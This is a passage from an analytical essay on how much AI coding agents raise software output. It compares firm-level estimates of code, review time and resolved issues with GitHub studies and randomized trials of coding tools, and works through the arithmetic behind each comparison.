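The extra months might explain the increase. If the gain in issues was 3 percent up to March 2026 and the five new months make up half of the observations after adoption, the gain in those months would have to average about 24 percent to bring the overall figure to 13.7 percent. The same calculation for lines of code gives 58 percent, so pass-through in the new months would be about 0.42. If the new months make up a third of the observations, the gains would be about 35 and 72 percent, and pass-through would be 0.49.

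Such an increase could be due to delay, because engineers may have written a lot of code in the winter that customers didn't get until the spring. Firms may also have learned to use agents better, or started dividing their work into smaller issues. But the intervals are so wide that chance could explain much of the change. With lines of code up by 44 percent, a true gain in issues of 27 percent would mean a pass-through of 0.61, and no true gain would mean that none of the extra code became finished software. Uncertainty about the gain in code widens the range further.

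Issues that involve little or no coding lower the ratio. In Chen and Stratton's earlier post, only 54 percent of tasks were exposed to AI before adoption, and adoption sped up those tasks more than the others. If all of the 13.7 percent gain came from exposed tasks, the number of those tasks completed must have risen by about 25 percent, and their pass-through would be 0.58 instead of 0.31. This assumes that the paper counts every kind of issue and that the 54 percent still applies. The 0.58 figure is more useful for understanding coding work, and 0.31 for understanding the firm as a whole, which has to do the other tasks as well.

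Low pass-through alone doesn't show that work is being held up. If an agent only adds unnecessary code, pass-through is zero even though no work is waiting on anyone. Evidence of a bottleneck has to come from code review records.

### Checking whether issues got bigger

If issues got bigger after adoption, a count of them would understate the gain. Resolution time can't show whether they did, because agents might change both the size of an issue and the speed of the work. If a typical issue takes three days instead of four, it could be a smaller job or the same job done faster with an agent's help.

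In the August version, Chen and Stratton deal with this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue. A model of this kind generally learns from past issues which types take longest, then predicts a time for every issue, regardless of how long it actually took. If the average prediction stays at four days while the actual time falls to three, engineers are doing the same kind of work faster. A rise in the average prediction to five days would mean that the issues themselves had become larger.

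A model trained on issues resolved with AI would learn the faster times and might then rate a big job as a short one. Using only issues from before adoption avoids this.

Chen and Stratton found no evidence that adoption changed the average predicted length. This makes a large gain in the form of bigger issues less likely, but a modest one is still possible. If issues became 10 percent larger, the August limit of 12 percent more issues would allow total work to rise by 23 percent (1.12 × 1.10 = 1.23).

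The information in an issue also limits how good a prediction can be. While studying which tasks suit coding agents, Atlassian found that a lot of Jira items have a one-line summary and no description. "Add PDF button to invoices" could mean an afternoon's work, or three weeks' work if the invoices must support forty currencies and a right-to-left alphabet. In *Towards an Interpretable Analysis for Estimating the Resolution Time of Software Issues*, Nastos, Diamantopoulos and colleagues (2025) treat relying on text alone as a weakness of earlier prediction methods. Other details in Jira, such as an issue's priority and the person responsible for it, could improve the predictions.

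Teams that adopt agents may also write longer issue descriptions, because a fuller description helps an agent. A model might then overestimate the size of each job from the longer text. If teams also divided their work into smaller issues, the two effects could cancel out in the average prediction.

Some improvements would not appear in the predictions. Jellyfish suggested that engineers may spend the time they save on extra testing. If our engineer writes twenty tests for the PDF button instead of three, the issue's description and predicted length stay the same. The button is more reliable, but it still counts as one resolved issue of the usual size.

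In their earlier post, Chen and Stratton had already used machine learning on Jira text to extend GPT-4o mini's labels from a 1 percent sample to all of the issues. GPT-4o mini labeled each issue in the sample by kind of work and by whether it needed technical, executive or collaborative skill. A smaller language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each description into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "fix crash on login" gets numbers close to those of "app closes when user signs in". A neural network was then trained to predict GPT-4o mini's labels from the embeddings.

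The network is small by current standards, with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It produces 19 yes-or-no labels, although the categories and skills in the post add up to only 15.

The same approach could predict an issue's length if the network were trained on the number of days that past issues took. Jira already records this, so GPT-4o mini wouldn't have to label anything. But the introduction to the August version refers only to "machine learning methods", so it isn't clear whether the paper reuses the embeddings, the network or neither. The earlier post shows that Chen and Stratton could do this kind of analysis on millions of issues, but it isn't evidence that their length predictions are accurate.

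### Bug reports

Issues include bugs, so if an agent breaks the login page and an engineer repairs it, the repair counts as a resolved issue, just as the PDF button does. A firm could therefore seem to finish more software because its agents were creating more problems to fix.

According to Woodruff, the November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer, with an estimate slightly below zero. This makes it hard to attribute the 13.7 percent gain to bug fixes. If a firm resolves 100 issues a month and 25 are bug fixes, those fixes would have to rise to 39, or by 56 percent, to raise the total by about 14 on their own. Bug reports would presumably have risen by about as much, and an increase that large would be hard to miss unless the estimate was extremely imprecise.

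If bug reports per developer stayed the same while pull requests rose by 35.7 percent, bug reports per pull request fell by about 26 percent. Careful reviewers may be catching more mistakes before the code is merged. But customers can take months to find a bug, and some of the code from the summer of 2026 was only weeks old when the data ended. Teams may also file fewer reports if an agent can fix a small bug as soon as somebody notices it.

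Counting bug reports also doesn't measure how serious each problem is. Woodruff mentions that in one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required senior approval for all AI-generated code. A few such failures could cost a company a lot of money while barely changing its number of bug reports.

### Employment and output per worker

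The August estimate of 0.12 more issues is per worker, so the change in a firm's total output also depends on how its number of workers changed. If output per worker rose by 12 percent and the firm cut its engineers by 10 percent, total output would rise by less than 1 percent (1.12 × 0.90 = 1.008). If output per worker didn't change and the firm hired 10 percent more engineers, total output would rise by 10 percent.

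Engineers write most of the code, so their employment matters most here. If each engineer writes 30 percent more code, an engineering department could produce its old amount with 23 percent fewer people (1 ÷ 1.30 = 0.77). The August limit on job losses among engineers, 13.8 percent, is loose, but it rules out cuts that deep, on average.

If the interval is roughly centered on zero, the data also fit an increase of about 14 percent in the number of engineers. A firm with 14 percent more engineers, each resolving 5 percent more issues, would resolve about 20 percent more in total. The August limit of 12 percent therefore applies to the typical worker's output, and a growing firm's total could have risen by more.

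The tight estimate for total employment can narrow the range of possible effects on engineers, but only at firms where they make up a large part of the staff. If engineers are half of the workforce and no other jobs change, a fall of more than 5.8 percent in their number would lower total employment by more than 2.9 percent, which the August version rules out. If they are a fifth of the workforce, even a 13.8 percent fall would lower total employment by only 2.8 percent, so the estimate for total employment doesn't narrow the range any further.

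## Locating the loss in code review

Agents raised code output much more than the number of resolved issues, so some of the gain is lost between writing the code and closing the issue. To find out where, Chen and Stratton run the same comparison of early, late and non-adopting firms on the steps in between. Instead of lines of code per worker, the outcome might be the average time a firm's pull requests spent in review that month, or the share that reviewers sent back.

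These estimates depend on the same adoption dates and the same parallel trends assumption as the ones for code.

### The review estimates

| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Review time, from submission to approval | 49% | 56.1% |
| Time waiting for a reviewer | – | 59.9% |
| Time in active review | – | 58.5% |
| Share of pull requests sent back for changes | up 0.12 from 0.13 | – |
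| Comments per pull request | 35% | 38.6% |
| Share of workers who review | 14% | – |
| Coding labor | – | −22.7% |
| Review labor | – | 43.4% |

The August numbers come from Pipeline Mag and the November numbers from Woodruff. The change in the share of pull requests sent back is in percentage points. Reviewers asked for changes on about 13% of pull requests before adoption and about 25% after.

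At the November estimate of a 56.1 percent increase, a firm that used to approve a pull request in two days would take a little over three. That increase is smaller than the November increases in both waiting time and active review time. If the total were just the sum of those two, its increase would lie between theirs. The total may include another part that grew less, such as the time the pull request's author spends on requested changes, or the three estimates may use slightly different sets of pull requests.

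"Active review" is probably elapsed time too, since GitHub records when reviewers comment but not how long they spend reading. If reviewers worked 58.5 percent longer on each of 35.7 percent more pull requests, their total hours would rise by 115 percent (1.585 × 1.357 = 2.15), but review labor rose by only 43.4 percent. So during much of the extra active time, the pull request is probably sitting half-reviewed while the reviewer does something else.

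A few forgotten pull requests can also raise an average a lot. Suppose a firm approves 100 pull requests a month, each after two days. Its engineers then start using agents to try out ideas, which adds five pull requests a month that somebody approves only after 25 days. The average rises 55 percent, to 3.1 days, even though the other 100 still take two days each. The median wouldn't change, so it would be a useful check on the 56.1 percent.

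### More pull requests and more repeat reviews

Reviewers have more to do after adoption because more pull requests arrive and more of them need a second look. The table below is only an illustration. It uses the August estimates for pull requests and the share sent back, and assumes that reviewers return a pull request at most once.

| | Pull requests | Share returned | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
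| Before the agent | 100 | 13% | 113 |
| More pull requests only | 123 | 13% | 139 |
| More returns only | 100 | 25% | 125 |
| Both | 123 | 25% | 154 |

The firm needs 36 percent more reviews. If reviewers are as likely to send back a corrected pull request as a new one, some pull requests need three or four reviews, and the increase is 43 percent.

Pipeline Mag argues that the problem is the quality of the drafts, not their number, because pull requests didn't get significantly bigger but reviewers sent many more of them back. The table doesn't support that very well, since the extra pull requests alone would add 23 percent to the number of reviews, and the extra returns alone would add only 11 percent. The comment counts support it better, because comments per pull request rose by 35 percent, more than the number of pull requests did. Whether reviews or comments are the better measure depends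 on how much work a second review takes, which can range from a minute for a typo fix to perhaps a whole afternoon for a rewritten payment function.

The share of workers who review rose by 14 percent, while the number of reviews in the example rose by 36 percent. If the workforce stayed the same size, each reviewer would have about 19 percent more reviews to do (1.36 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 1.19).

The number of unfinished reviews grows even faster. The average number of open pull requests equals the number that arrive each day times the average number of days each one takes. A firm that gets 20 a day and approves them in two days has 40 open. With the November increases, it gets about 27 a day and takes 3.1 days to approve each, so it has about 85 open.

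### From coding to reviewing

According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that coding labor fell by 22.7 percent and review labor rose by 43.4 percent. He reads this as firms moving people toward review. The shift needn't involve a formal decision, since an engineer whose agent writes a feature has time to review some of the many open pull requests.

The two percentages have different bases, so they don't show whether review took up all the time that agents saved. Review would have taken up all of it if engineers used to spend about a third of their coding and review time on review. Out of 100 hours, coding would fall from 66 to 51 and review would rise from 34 to 49. If they used to spend only a fifth on review, coding would fall from 80 hours to 62 and review would rise from 20 to 29, leaving 9 hours for anything else.

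Coding became much more productive. Firms opened 35.7 percent more pull requests with 22.7 percent less coding labor, or about 76 percent more per unit of coding labor (1.357 ÷ 0.773 = 1.76). They opened about 5 percent fewer per unit of review labor. Both ratios use the labor figures as measures of time, but Jellyfish infers time from activity, so an engineer who supervises an agent for an hour and then makes one commit may have done more coding work than the records show.

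### The model of drafts and reviews

Chen and Stratton connect these results with a model of software production in which AI changes both how fast workers produce drafts and how good the drafts are. Faster coding sends more drafts to review, and worse drafts take more reviewing, so either change can create a bottleneck.

Neither the introduction to the August version nor Woodruff's post gives the model's equations. A much simpler model can still show how speed and quality interact. Suppose a team has H hours a month for coding and review, and can move people freely between the two. The number of pull requests it finishes is

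F = H ÷ [c + (1 + q)r]

- c is the hours it takes to write one pull request.
- r is the hours one review takes.
- q is the share of pull requests that reviewers return, once each.

The formula leaves out the time authors spend on corrections. The table uses invented values for a team with 1,000 hours and two-hour reviews.

| | Coding hours per pull request | Share returned | Finished pull requests |
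|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 8 | 13% | 97 |
| Agent, drafts as good as before | 4 | 13% | 160 |
| Agent, worse drafts | 4 | 25% | 154 |
| Agent, worse drafts, no extra review hours | 4 | 25% | 88 |

In the last row, the team writes code twice as fast but finishes fewer pull requests than it did without the agent. It spent about 220 hours a month on review without the agent, and with worse drafts those hours are enough for only 88 pull requests. To get from 88 to 154, the team has to cut its coding hours by about a fifth and raise its review hours by three-quarters. The November labor estimates also show a shift toward review, but a smaller one.

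Better drafts are the only way to get from 154 to 160 pull requests without speeding up coding or review. This may be the point of a passage in the August version, quoted by Pipeline Mag, which says that if the effect comes through quality, relief "would require improvements in the technology itself". In the invented example, though, the team loses only six pull requests to poor draft quality and 66 to the failure to move people. Quality would matter more if bad drafts also made each review longer.

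Quality here means the state of the draft when it reaches the reviewer. Jellyfish's early statement that code quality didn't seem to be suffering seems to contradict what Chen and Stratton wrote in August. Both can be true if reviewers catch the extra mistakes, which is how Woodruff reads the November results. Earlier that week he had written that most teams using AI approve code without really reading it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

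### The five-year simulation

The November version ends with a simulation of the next five years. As Woodruff describes it, if review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4 percent. These increases amount to growth of about 10 and 35 percent a year.

"Continues at its current pace" could mean that a review takes as long in 2031 as it does today, or that review keeps improving at today's rate. The first meaning is probably correct, since output levels off.

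In the simple formula, output has a ceiling because the team would still have to review everything even if coding took no time. A ceiling 57.8 percent above today's output would mean that coding takes up about 37 percent of the work today (1 − 1 ÷ 1.578 = 0.37), or nearly four days in ten.

Woodruff gives only the assumption about review, but any simulation of this kind also needs assumptions about:

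- **Coding speed.** If coding and review are the only steps and the number of workers is fixed, output can rise by 341.4 percent only if both become about 4.4 times as fast.
- **Draft quality.** Agents that make fewer mistakes would reduce the number of repeat reviews, even if each review took as long as before.
- **Workers.** A firm could hire more reviewers, or lay off engineers as coding gets faster.
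- **The other steps.** Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and deploy it. If these steps don't speed up, one of them becomes the next bottleneck.
- **Demand.** A company with 4.4 times the capacity needs 4.4 times as many features worth building.

The gap between the scenarios illustrates how much review could matter, but neither number is much use as a forecast. Firms are unlikely to leave review unchanged for five years if they lose that much to it, and the agents have also been changing quickly.

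Woodruff worries that the 341.4 percent figure will tempt companies to make review look faster, for example by letting an AI model approve another model's code. Approval times would then fall even if nobody understood the changes, and the bottleneck would appear to be gone in any future study that measured only approval times.

### The interviews and the approval rules

Pipeline Mag reports that the junior engineer who told Chen and Stratton how quickly people could make commits also complained that "code review was still the bottleneck". Only one senior engineer, who looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week, could approve changes on the project.

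The estimates can't show how an ordinary review schedule turns into a long wait. If a reviewer looks once a week, a new pull request waits three and a half days on average, and each return adds another week. The average time to approval, which doesn't depend on how fast the code was written, is 4.4 days if 13 percent of pull requests are returned and about 5.3 days if 25 percent are. That is a 19 percent increase, even before any rise in the number of pull requests.

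The same engineer worked at the company that began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after its outages, so the best anecdote for the bottleneck comes from a firm that had made its review stricter. If many firms did this, reviewers might be sending back more pull requests because their standards had risen rather than because the code had got worse.

The other estimates don't fit this explanation very well. If only senior engineers could approve most of the code, fewer people should be reviewing, but the share of workers who review rose by 14 percent. Such a rule should also lengthen the wait for a reviewer more than the review itself, yet the two rose almost equally in November. Neither point is conclusive, because junior engineers can still comment on code they aren't allowed to approve, and senior engineers may read more slowly after an outage.

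Timing would be better evidence. A surge in pull requests should slow review soon after adoption, while a rule that follows an outage should slow it when the rule starts, perhaps months later. If reviewers at adopting firms also started returning more pull requests that people wrote without AI, their standards had probably changed.

Even if stricter rules explain a lot of the slowdown, the agents may still have caused it. A firm that adopts an agent, has an outage because of it and then requires senior approval is slower because it adopted the agent. Whether the slowdown comes from strict rules or bad drafts matters more for what the firm should do next. It can relax a rule that turns out to be too strict, but it can do little about bad drafts except wait for a better agent or give the current one better instructions.

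With only 21 interviews, it's hard to say how common such rules are. Woodruff treats the outage story as a single anecdote, which seems right.

### Who reviews the code

Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews in the November data. He argues that this is why a company can't remove the bottleneck simply by hiring. A new engineer can start writing code with an agent on her first day, but it may take her months to learn the billing system well enough to notice that a change will break refunds.

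The argument is plausible, but the 82.8 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often a randomly chosen colleague would have known the code. On a team of five where everybody has worked on everything, a random colleague would always know it. At a firm with 500 engineers and dozens of products, 82.8 percent would mean that teams choose their reviewers carefully. The interpretation also depends on what counts as knowing the code. An engineer who counts because an agent once changed a file on her behalf may know very little about it.

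AI review tools could add capacity without hiring. Nearly 80 percent of firms had used them by March 2026, according to Pipeline Mag, but the tools appeared on only 10.8 percent of pull requests and wrote 23.3 percent of the comments.

Those two shares also mean that when the tools review a pull request, they leave, on average, more than twice as many comments as the average pull request gets in total (0.233 ÷ 0.108 = 2.2).

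AI-written comments could distort the comment estimate. Suppose a firm's pull requests used to get 100 comments, all from people, and the same number of pull requests now get 135. If AI tools wrote 23.3 percent of the 135, people wrote about 104, barely more than before. This is an extreme case, because comparison firms also use the tools, and the AI comments there would cancel out some of the difference. Counting only comments written by people would remove the problem.

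Jellyfish tried an AI reviewer called Bugbot on its own code. The company reports that the same developers more than doubled their output, but that pull requests took longer to get through even though reviewers requested 39 percent fewer changes. It attributes the delay to twice as many pull requests competing for human attention. This is one company's account of itself, and Bugbot users' pull requests were 82 percent smaller than other people's, so some of the doubling may just reflect work being split into smaller pieces.

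### Slower review and lost output

Slower review delays software but doesn't necessarily reduce the rate at which a firm finishes work. If approval takes 3.1 days instead of two, customers get each feature about a day later. A firm that resolves 120 issues a month would fall four or five issues behind once, then continue resolving 120 a month. That one-time loss is about 0.3 percent of the issues it resolves in a year.

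A growing backlog, which would be more serious, doesn't fit the estimates either. Suppose a firm used to open and approve 100 pull requests a month. It now opens 136 but can approve only 114, an increase roughly equal to the November gain in resolved issues. The backlog grows by 22 a month and reaches 264 after a year. If reviewers took the oldest first, a new pull request would then wait about 70 days. The reported increase in approval time is 56.1 percent, or about one extra day on a two-day review, so most of the extra pull requests must be leaving the queue somehow.

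Some code changes may drop out during review because reviewers reject them or their authors give up. That would be a real loss in review, although not a bad one if the code was poor. Review also reduces output if engineers stop and wait for approval, or if they spend time reviewing that they would otherwise have spent building. The labor estimates are some evidence that reviewing takes time away from building.

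But reviewers may also be approving most of the extra pull requests, and these may resolve few extra issues because they contain repairs, small pieces of a larger job or code that nobody needed. The agents would then have caused both the slow review and the small gain in output, and hiring more reviewers would only get the unneeded code approved sooner.

The number of approved pull requests would help show whether the loss occurred in code review. If submissions rose by 35.7 percent but approvals rose by only about 14 percent, the gain was lost in review. If approvals also rose by 35.7 percent, most of the loss occurred elsewhere.

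## Comparing the estimates with studies of other designs

Every estimate from the Jellyfish data relies on the same adoption dates and comparison firms, so a mistake in either could affect the results for code, review and finished software at once. Studies with different weaknesses provide a check. If Chen and Stratton's adoption dates are inaccurate, their estimates are probably too low, but a study that dates adoption another way won't share that error. Agreement is much weaker evidence when two studies have the same flaw, since two studies that compare eager adopters with reluctant ones could both be wrong in the same way.

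The other studies cover different tools, workers and outcomes, so we shouldn't expect their estimates to match exactly. A more useful test is whether the differences in design are large enough to explain the differences in results.

### Heavy and light users in Jellyfish's benchmark

In March 2026, Jellyfish announced that companies in the top quarter for AI adoption had twice the pull request throughput of low adopters over the previous three months. The heaviest users reportedly merged 2.2 pull requests per engineer per week, 96 percent more than the 1.12 merged by the lightest users. Chen and Stratton used records from the same platform and estimated that agents raised pull requests by 23 percent in the August version of their study and 35.7 percent in the November version.

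Some of that difference is legitimate, because the benchmark compares firms where most engineers use AI with firms where few do. Suppose 90 percent of engineers use AI at the heavy firms and 20 percent at the light ones, and each user opens 65 percent more pull requests. The heavy firms would then open 40 percent more pull requests per engineer than the light ones (1.585 ÷ 1.13 = 1.40). For AI to explain the whole 96 percent gap, each user would have to open nearly three times as many pull requests as before. It seems more likely that the heavy firms were already ahead, perhaps because they had better managers or a habit of making small changes.

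In its post about testing the AI reviewer Bugbot, Jellyfish named selection bias as a major challenge, since developers who adopt AI quickly may already be more productive. But in the March announcement, Arcolano said that the most aggressive adopters "are pulling away from the pack". A gap measured over a single three-month period can't support that claim about change over time.

In his comparison of epics, Arcolano did check one other explanation, that the heavy users were just dividing their work into smaller projects. They probably weren't, because the median epic had six tasks in every group. He also reported that heavy users spent 25 percent less effort on each epic. This adds little evidence, because a firm that finishes more epics with the same number of engineers will almost automatically have fewer engineer-months per epic.

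### Individual developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers by combining public GitHub activity with Microsoft's confidential records of Copilot use. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code from the developer's first commit to CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent, and adoption of Codex from the first pull request with the agent's label.

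Chen and Stratton matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks. People often try a new tool when they are busy, so a comparison with an idle developer would exaggerate its effect. Going back a year also avoids comparison developers whose AI use goes undetected. However, anything else that made developers more active in 2025 than in 2024 will look like an effect of the tool.

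The table gives the estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, from the May 2026 version.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 148.3% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
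| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | – | 30.5% |

The paper's headline figures are rounded totals of 180 percent for commits, 50 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases. Each total adds the effects from three columns, but the researchers did not observe anyone adopting the tools in all three. The autocomplete users adopted Copilot in 2022, and the agent users are mostly different people who started in 2025. If the agent users' starting level already included a gain from autocomplete, multiplying the effects would be more accurate than adding them and would give about 230 percent for commits.

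The release estimates come from a much smaller group, because the method drops anyone who made no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. For GitHub's autonomous agent, that leaves about 7,300 of 57,400 adopters. The result also depends heavily on Claude Code, whose users made 29 percent more releases, while the estimates for Codex and for Copilot's interactive agent were close to zero.

To estimate how much of the effect came from busy people trying new tools, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a program that packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer. Developers who started using Docker made 23 percent more commits in the long run. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so the bias may be smaller than 23 percent. Even the full 23 percent is much smaller than the 109 percent increase for agents working alongside the developer.

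They also followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The group's gain in commits held fairly steady for months, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Wider adoption can't explain the rise, since nobody joined the group later. The rise is good evidence that better models increase the effect of a tool people already have, which is one possible reason Chen and Stratton's November estimates are higher than their August ones.

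Chen and Stratton's records end when somebody resolves an issue, but Demirer and colleagues looked at whether people use the new software. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly the same, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Either many of the new apps are poor or people have trouble finding them, and the data don't show which. These are simple trends with no comparison group.

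### The elasticity of substitution

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. At zero, a firm needs the two in fixed proportions. For example, if every pull request needs exactly one review, doubling the pull requests without more reviewing doesn't increase output. At one or above, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is fairly close to fixed proportions.

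With their estimates, the gain at the next stage is

G = [0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

- A is the previous stage's output as a multiple of its old level.
- G is the next stage's output as a multiple of its old level.
- The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25.
- The 0.75 means that a small gain of 1 percent at one stage raises output at the next by 0.75 percent.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting that into the formula gives 1.54, a 54 percent gain in files changed. Putting 1.54 back in gives the gain in commits, and the same step is repeated up to releases.

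| Gain from autocomplete | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The formula also implies that if only the first stage sped up, even an unlimited amount of code would raise files by 59 percent and releases by just over 9 percent. In this model, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gains possible from faster typing. Agents working alongside the developer raised releases by 20 percent, so they must have helped with later stages too. Demirer and colleagues interpret their results the same way.

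The fit is close, but the researchers chose two numbers to match five and assumed that every stage works the same way. They call the model highly stylized. It also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, whereas Chen and Stratton's November estimates show review labor rising by 43.4 percent. A firm that moves people to the slow step should lose less of the gain than the formula predicts. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends something similar, putting more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software.

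An elasticity of 0.25 isn't direct evidence of a bottleneck in review either, because Demirer and colleagues only infer that people are the constraint from how the gains shrink. Chen and Stratton measured review but not releases, so the two studies complement each other.

### Why the gains in code are so different

Agents working alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741 percent on GitHub, compared with 44 percent for agents in Chen and Stratton's November version. Chen and Stratton attribute their lower estimates to measuring adoption by firm, which averages users with non-users. That explanation fits pull requests quite well. If 55 percent of engineers at adopting firms used agents and each opened 65 percent more pull requests, the firm's total would rise by 36 percent. For lines of code, the same explanation would require only 6 percent of engineers to be using agents. The share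 can't be both 55 percent and 6 percent, so something else must account for much of the difference in lines.

The estimates differ partly because the studies take averages differently. Demirer and colleagues average the developers' percentage gains, so a developer who makes one commit a week counts as much as one who makes 100.

Weighting matters because the least active developers gained the most in percentage terms. With agents working alongside them, the least active quarter, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, made 217 percent more commits, while the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7, made 62 percent more. Weighting the four quarters by their original output lowers the estimated gain from 109 percent to about 70 percent. Chen and Stratton appear to measure absolute changes in output and divide them by the baseline mean, so their estimates should be closer to a weighted average.

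The work is different too. The GitHub data cover only public projects, many of which belong to one person who can start something new at any time and approve their own work, whereas an engineer at a company has colleagues, assigned issues and a reviewer. A new project also tends to begin with thousands of lines of generated setup code.

However, Awan's study of GitHub found that coding effort stayed about the same after developers' projects adopted agents, while testing improved slightly. Reviews got faster both in projects with agents and in those without, so her study doesn't support the idea that agents cause a review bottleneck. But she measured how developers behave as reviewers, and a reviewer can spend less time on each pull request while the queue gets longer.

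### Pass-through in the two studies

The two studies' estimates are much closer for how much of the gain in code reaches finished software. The table shows the gain in finished output divided by the gain in code, using releases as finished output for Demirer and colleagues and resolved issues for Chen and Stratton.

| Measure of code | Demirer and colleagues, agents working alongside the developer | Chen and Stratton, agents, November version |
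|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Commits | 0.19 | – |
| Pull requests | 0.31 | 0.38 |

About a third of the gain in pull requests passed through in both studies. The ratios based on lines of code differ by a factor of ten, mostly because the number of lines grew so much on GitHub. Pull requests are the better basis for comparing the studies, since verbose code from an agent doesn't directly affect their number.

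Even so, the close match is partly luck. Given the November interval for resolved issues, Chen and Stratton's 0.38 could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.75. Counting releases can also understate a gain. A project that releases a new version every month may keep that schedule after its developers adopt an agent, but put twice as many features in each version. The number of releases wouldn't rise, so 0.31 could easily be too low.

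### Randomized trials of coding tools

A randomized trial avoids the selection problem by assigning the tool at random. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials of Copilot that companies had run for their own purposes.

| Company | Developers | Trial period | Unit of randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | some individuals, some teams |
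| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | individuals |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | teams, all with access by the end |

Developers who used Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The combined analysis included 4,867 developers, but the 95 percent interval is still wide, from about 6 to 46 percent, because output varies a lot from week to week and most developers complete no pull requests in a typical week.

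Low take-up also made the trials less precise. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of the developers who were offered Copilot signed up. Two reminder emails raised this to 42.5 percent, but the company soon had to end the trial because developers in the control group wanted Copilot too.

Cui and colleagues estimated the effect on people who used Copilot because they were offered it. Their method, instrumental variables, divides the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in take-up. With take-up of 42.5 percent in one group and 0.5 percent in the other, a 26 percent gain per user would appear as an 11 percent difference between the groups. Chen and Stratton's August estimate that assistants increased pull requests by 5 percent is more comparable to the 11 percent than to the 26 percent.

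Demirer and colleagues describe their autocomplete results as consistent with these trials, but the results match less closely when compared on the same measure. Their estimates are 36 percent for commits and 11 percent for pull requests, compared with 14 percent and 26 percent in the trials. The trials are imprecise enough that chance could explain the difference in pull requests, but it is less likely to explain the difference in commits.

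All three trials tested Copilot as it existed in 2022 and 2023, when it completed code as people typed. They are useful as history and for checking methods, but they contain no evidence about agents.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested newer tools in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The blog post *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved* reports that the developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed that it had made them 20 percent faster. This mistaken belief is a strong reason to use activity records, as Chen and Stratton do, instead of asking engineers how much time they save.

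The slowdown is out of date as a guide to current agents. In February 2026, METR reported that a follow-up trial pointed toward a speedup, but considered the data too weak to estimate its size. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most.

### Individual trials and whole firms

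A trial can show whether a tool makes an engineer faster, but it may miss a bottleneck she shares with colleagues. Suppose a firm gives an agent to a randomly chosen half of its engineers. Each half used to submit 100 pull requests a month, and reviewers can approve 200 in total. The half with the agent now submits 130.

| | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers with the agent | 130 | 113 |
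| Engineers without it | 100 | 87 |
| Whole firm | 230 | 200 |

If reviewers approve the same share of pull requests from each half, the trial will show that the agent raised approved pull requests by 30 percent, even though the firm's total hasn't changed. The engineers with the agent got more through review only because their colleagues got fewer through. Review time would be just as misleading, since both halves wait in the same queue and would show the same delay.

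Randomizing by team reduces this problem when teams review their own code. The Microsoft experiment assigned Copilot by team for 1,130 of its developers, with about six people per team. But teams may still share testers, release schedules and senior engineers with specialized knowledge. METR's trial is even less like a study of a firm, because it timed single tasks.

Chen and Stratton compare whole firms, so their estimates include the effects of a shared queue, but this design gives weaker evidence that the agent caused the change. The trials and the Jellyfish estimates could both be right even if an agent made every engineer 30 percent faster but the firm finished only 10 percent more.

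### Claude Code's spread on GitHub

Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, use a design much like Chen and Stratton's to ask whether an agent lets people work in more programming languages. They followed 5,346 developers on GitHub for 28 months and dated each developer's adoption from their first commit that listed Claude as a co-author. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to compare developers who adopted between April and September 2025 with developers who hadn't adopted yet but did so by January 2026.

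In the month of adoption, the number of languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Some of that increase could come from the agent's own commits, so Quispe and Xu removed every commit that listed Claude as a co-author, and about two-thirds of the effect remained.

Quispe and Xu still don't claim that Claude Code caused the increase. A developer who decides to write an app in Rust, a language she doesn't know, may install Claude Code for that reason. Her first Rust commit and her first Claude commit would come at the same time, even if she would have learned Rust anyway. Quispe and Xu point out that none of their checks on the outcomes can solve this problem, and they call their results "event-time associations rather than definitive causal effects".

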